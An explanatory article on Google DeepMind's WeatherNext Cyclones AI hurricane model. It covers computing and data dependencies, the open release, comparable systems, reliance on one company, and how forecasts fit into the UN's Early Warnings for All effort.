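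Physics-based models, by contrast, need some of the world's most expensive supercomputers, as Local 10 notes. The European ensemble's grid points are about 9 km apart, so it has roughly ten times as many points at each level of the atmosphere as an AI model with 28 km spacing. It also has to use short time steps to keep its equations stable. With 7.5-minute steps, a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps, compared with 60 for WeatherNext Cyclones.

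The AI model needs little computing power to produce a forecast, but training it took a lot. Alet and colleagues trained the network in six stages totalling more than half a million steps, and the system combines four separately trained networks. In the *Peer Review File*, the developers told referees that their training setup depended on TPUs and was too large for reviewers to replicate.

An agency also needs people to test the model, connect it to forecasters' software and watch for failures. The National Weather Service says the NHC and its partners tested AI tools thoroughly before using them for operational decisions. The NHC has not confirmed its budget for this work, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*.

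### The public data behind each forecast

WeatherNext Cyclones starts from the European centre's analysis, which combines observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. It cannot make a forecast directly from raw satellite or aircraft measurements. In real time it also needs the storm's observed position, which forecasting agencies provide. If the European centre stopped running its physics-based model, WeatherNext Cyclones would lose its starting point, even if no forecaster looked at the physics-based forecasts.

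The training data for WeatherNext Cyclones also come from public work. The ERA5 record contains decades of observations that the European centre processed with a 2016 version of its physics model. The storm records come from agencies that review each cyclone after it ends, and gaps in their work limit what the model can learn and how well its forecasts can be checked. One such gap concerns the distance from a storm's centre to its strongest winds, which matters for storm surge. A referee pointed out that the NHC began checking this figure after each season only in 2021, so most of the training values are of doubtful quality. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts the distance, but Alet and colleagues did not evaluate those forecasts because there were too few observations.

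Whether these public costs count depends on the decision. They hardly matter to an agency choosing whether to add the AI model to its guidance, because governments already pay for the observations and analyses. The relevant costs are computing and staff time, and even the low estimate of the benefit, $7m a year, is more than 100 times the $60,000 computing cost.

A government deciding whether AI can replace its public forecasting system has to count everything the AI depends on. The US National Weather Service alone had a budget of about $1bn in 2015, according to Molina and Rudik's comparison. Cutting observations to save money could make the AI forecasts worse, as well as all the others. One referee warned that presenting cyclone forecasting as a solved problem would be dangerous while some public weather work was losing its funding.

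### Who can run the model

Google DeepMind released the code and trained weights of WeatherNext Cyclones in August 2026, along with a newer model, WeatherNext 2. Its announcement lists operational forecasting among the permitted uses. Google licenses the code under Apache 2.0 and the other materials under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0. Both licences let governments and companies use and change the material if they keep the required notices and credits. Google offers no warranty, so an agency that relies on the model has to find and fix problems itself.

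A smaller version can run on one TPU in a free online notebook. Its grid points are about 111 km apart, and a 15-day forecast takes 20 to 25 seconds. Alet and colleagues describe it as a lightweight demonstration that does not reflect the full model's skill, although the announcement says that it "shows great performance". A weather service with little computing power would probably do better looking at the full model's forecasts on Weather Lab, Google's public website, than running the small version.

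Forecasters at both the NHC and the UK Met Office used the live forecasts in 2025. In China, the Zhejiang Meteorological Observatory used a different AI system, BaguanCyclone, throughout that year's typhoon season. *Enhancing AI-Based Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasting via Systematic Bias Correction* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's research arm built the system by adding two corrections to Baguan, its global AI weather model. One estimates the storm's centre more precisely than the model's grid allows, and the other estimates the maximum wind in the region around that centre. Across six ocean basins, the corrections cut Baguan's track error by 16% and its intensity error by 34%.

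In Zhejiang, the system's average errors were 86 km for track and 6.2 m/s (12 kt) for intensity. These averages are hard to compare with the NHC's errors, which rise steeply with lead time. Niu and colleagues also report that the forecasts supported the evacuation of 97,000 people during Typhoon Co-May in July 2025. This shows that officials had the forecasts when they acted, but they might have evacuated the same people based on older guidance.

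### What countries without regional models gain

The US regional hurricane model HAFS covers the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts track, intensity and size worldwide, which a referee called a substantial advantage. A country on the Indian Ocean with no regional model of its own could gain more from WeatherNext Cyclones than the United States does, because its existing intensity guidance may be much worse than the NHC's.

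Evidence is thinner for basins outside the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. Alet and colleagues limited their 2025 evaluation to those two because the storm records for other basins were still provisional. A referee asked whether patterns learned from the well-observed Atlantic might mislead the model in the Indian Ocean. Local forecasters would have to check the model against their own past storms.

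They would also have to convert its wind speeds. The model forecasts the highest one-minute average, which is the US definition of maximum wind, while many other agencies use a ten-minute average, which is lower for the same storm. A forecaster who overlooked the difference could put a storm in too high a category.

Many countries can benefit without running AI models themselves, because they rely on forecasts from a regional centre. Jamaica, for example, benefited from Google DeepMind's model through the NHC. Google's *Ask a Scientist* says "the additional day of warning" let Jamaican authorities make life-saving preparations, but the forecasters' notes on Melissa do not show an extra day of warning.

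### The risk of relying on one company

An agency that depends on a company's live forecasts is exposed to that company's decisions. Google, for example, could change the model mid-season, start charging or stop the service. The forecasts may also be late or missing. Cangialosi and colleagues note that some AI models were not consistently available in time for forecasters in 2025, and GDMI was missing early in the season.

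The open release makes this less of a problem, since an agency can keep a copy of the model and run it on rented chips. But that copy will become outdated as the European centre changes the analyses the model starts from and new storms add to the record. Few weather services could retrain a system of this size, so most would still depend on Google or another large organisation for updates.

Public alternatives are improving. With the correction announced in August 2026, the European centre's AI model, AIFS, forecasts intensity about as well as WeatherNext Cyclones. A forecaster with both systems has a backup if one becomes unavailable, though both start from the European centre's analyses, so they may share some errors.

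### Early Warnings for All

The United Nations launched Early Warnings for All in 2022 to protect everyone in the world with early warning systems by the end of 2027. The programme has four parts: understanding the risks, observing and forecasting hazards, communicating warnings, and preparing people to respond. A better AI model contributes mainly to the second.

Warning delivery and access to shelter can greatly affect how many people reach safety. Suppose the forecast gives enough notice for 90% of the people at risk, warnings reach 60% of those people, and half of those warned have somewhere safe to go and a way to get there. Then 27% of the people at risk reach safety.

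| Change | People who reach safety |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Forecast gives enough notice for everyone | 30% |
| Warnings reach 90% instead of 60% | 41% |
| 80% of those warned can get to safety, instead of 50% | 43% |

In this example, a perfect forecast would help far less than more phone alerts, loudspeakers, buses or shelters. The order would change in a place with good shelters and poor forecasts. Jamaica in 2025 was closer to the example, because few people went to shelters despite days of warning.

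Even when the software is free, a weather service needs staff at every stage. Someone has to judge whether the AI forecast is believable, turn it into a warning in the local language and phone the official who can open schools as shelters. A small service with one forecaster on duty may gain more from adding a second than from a thousand-member ensemble.
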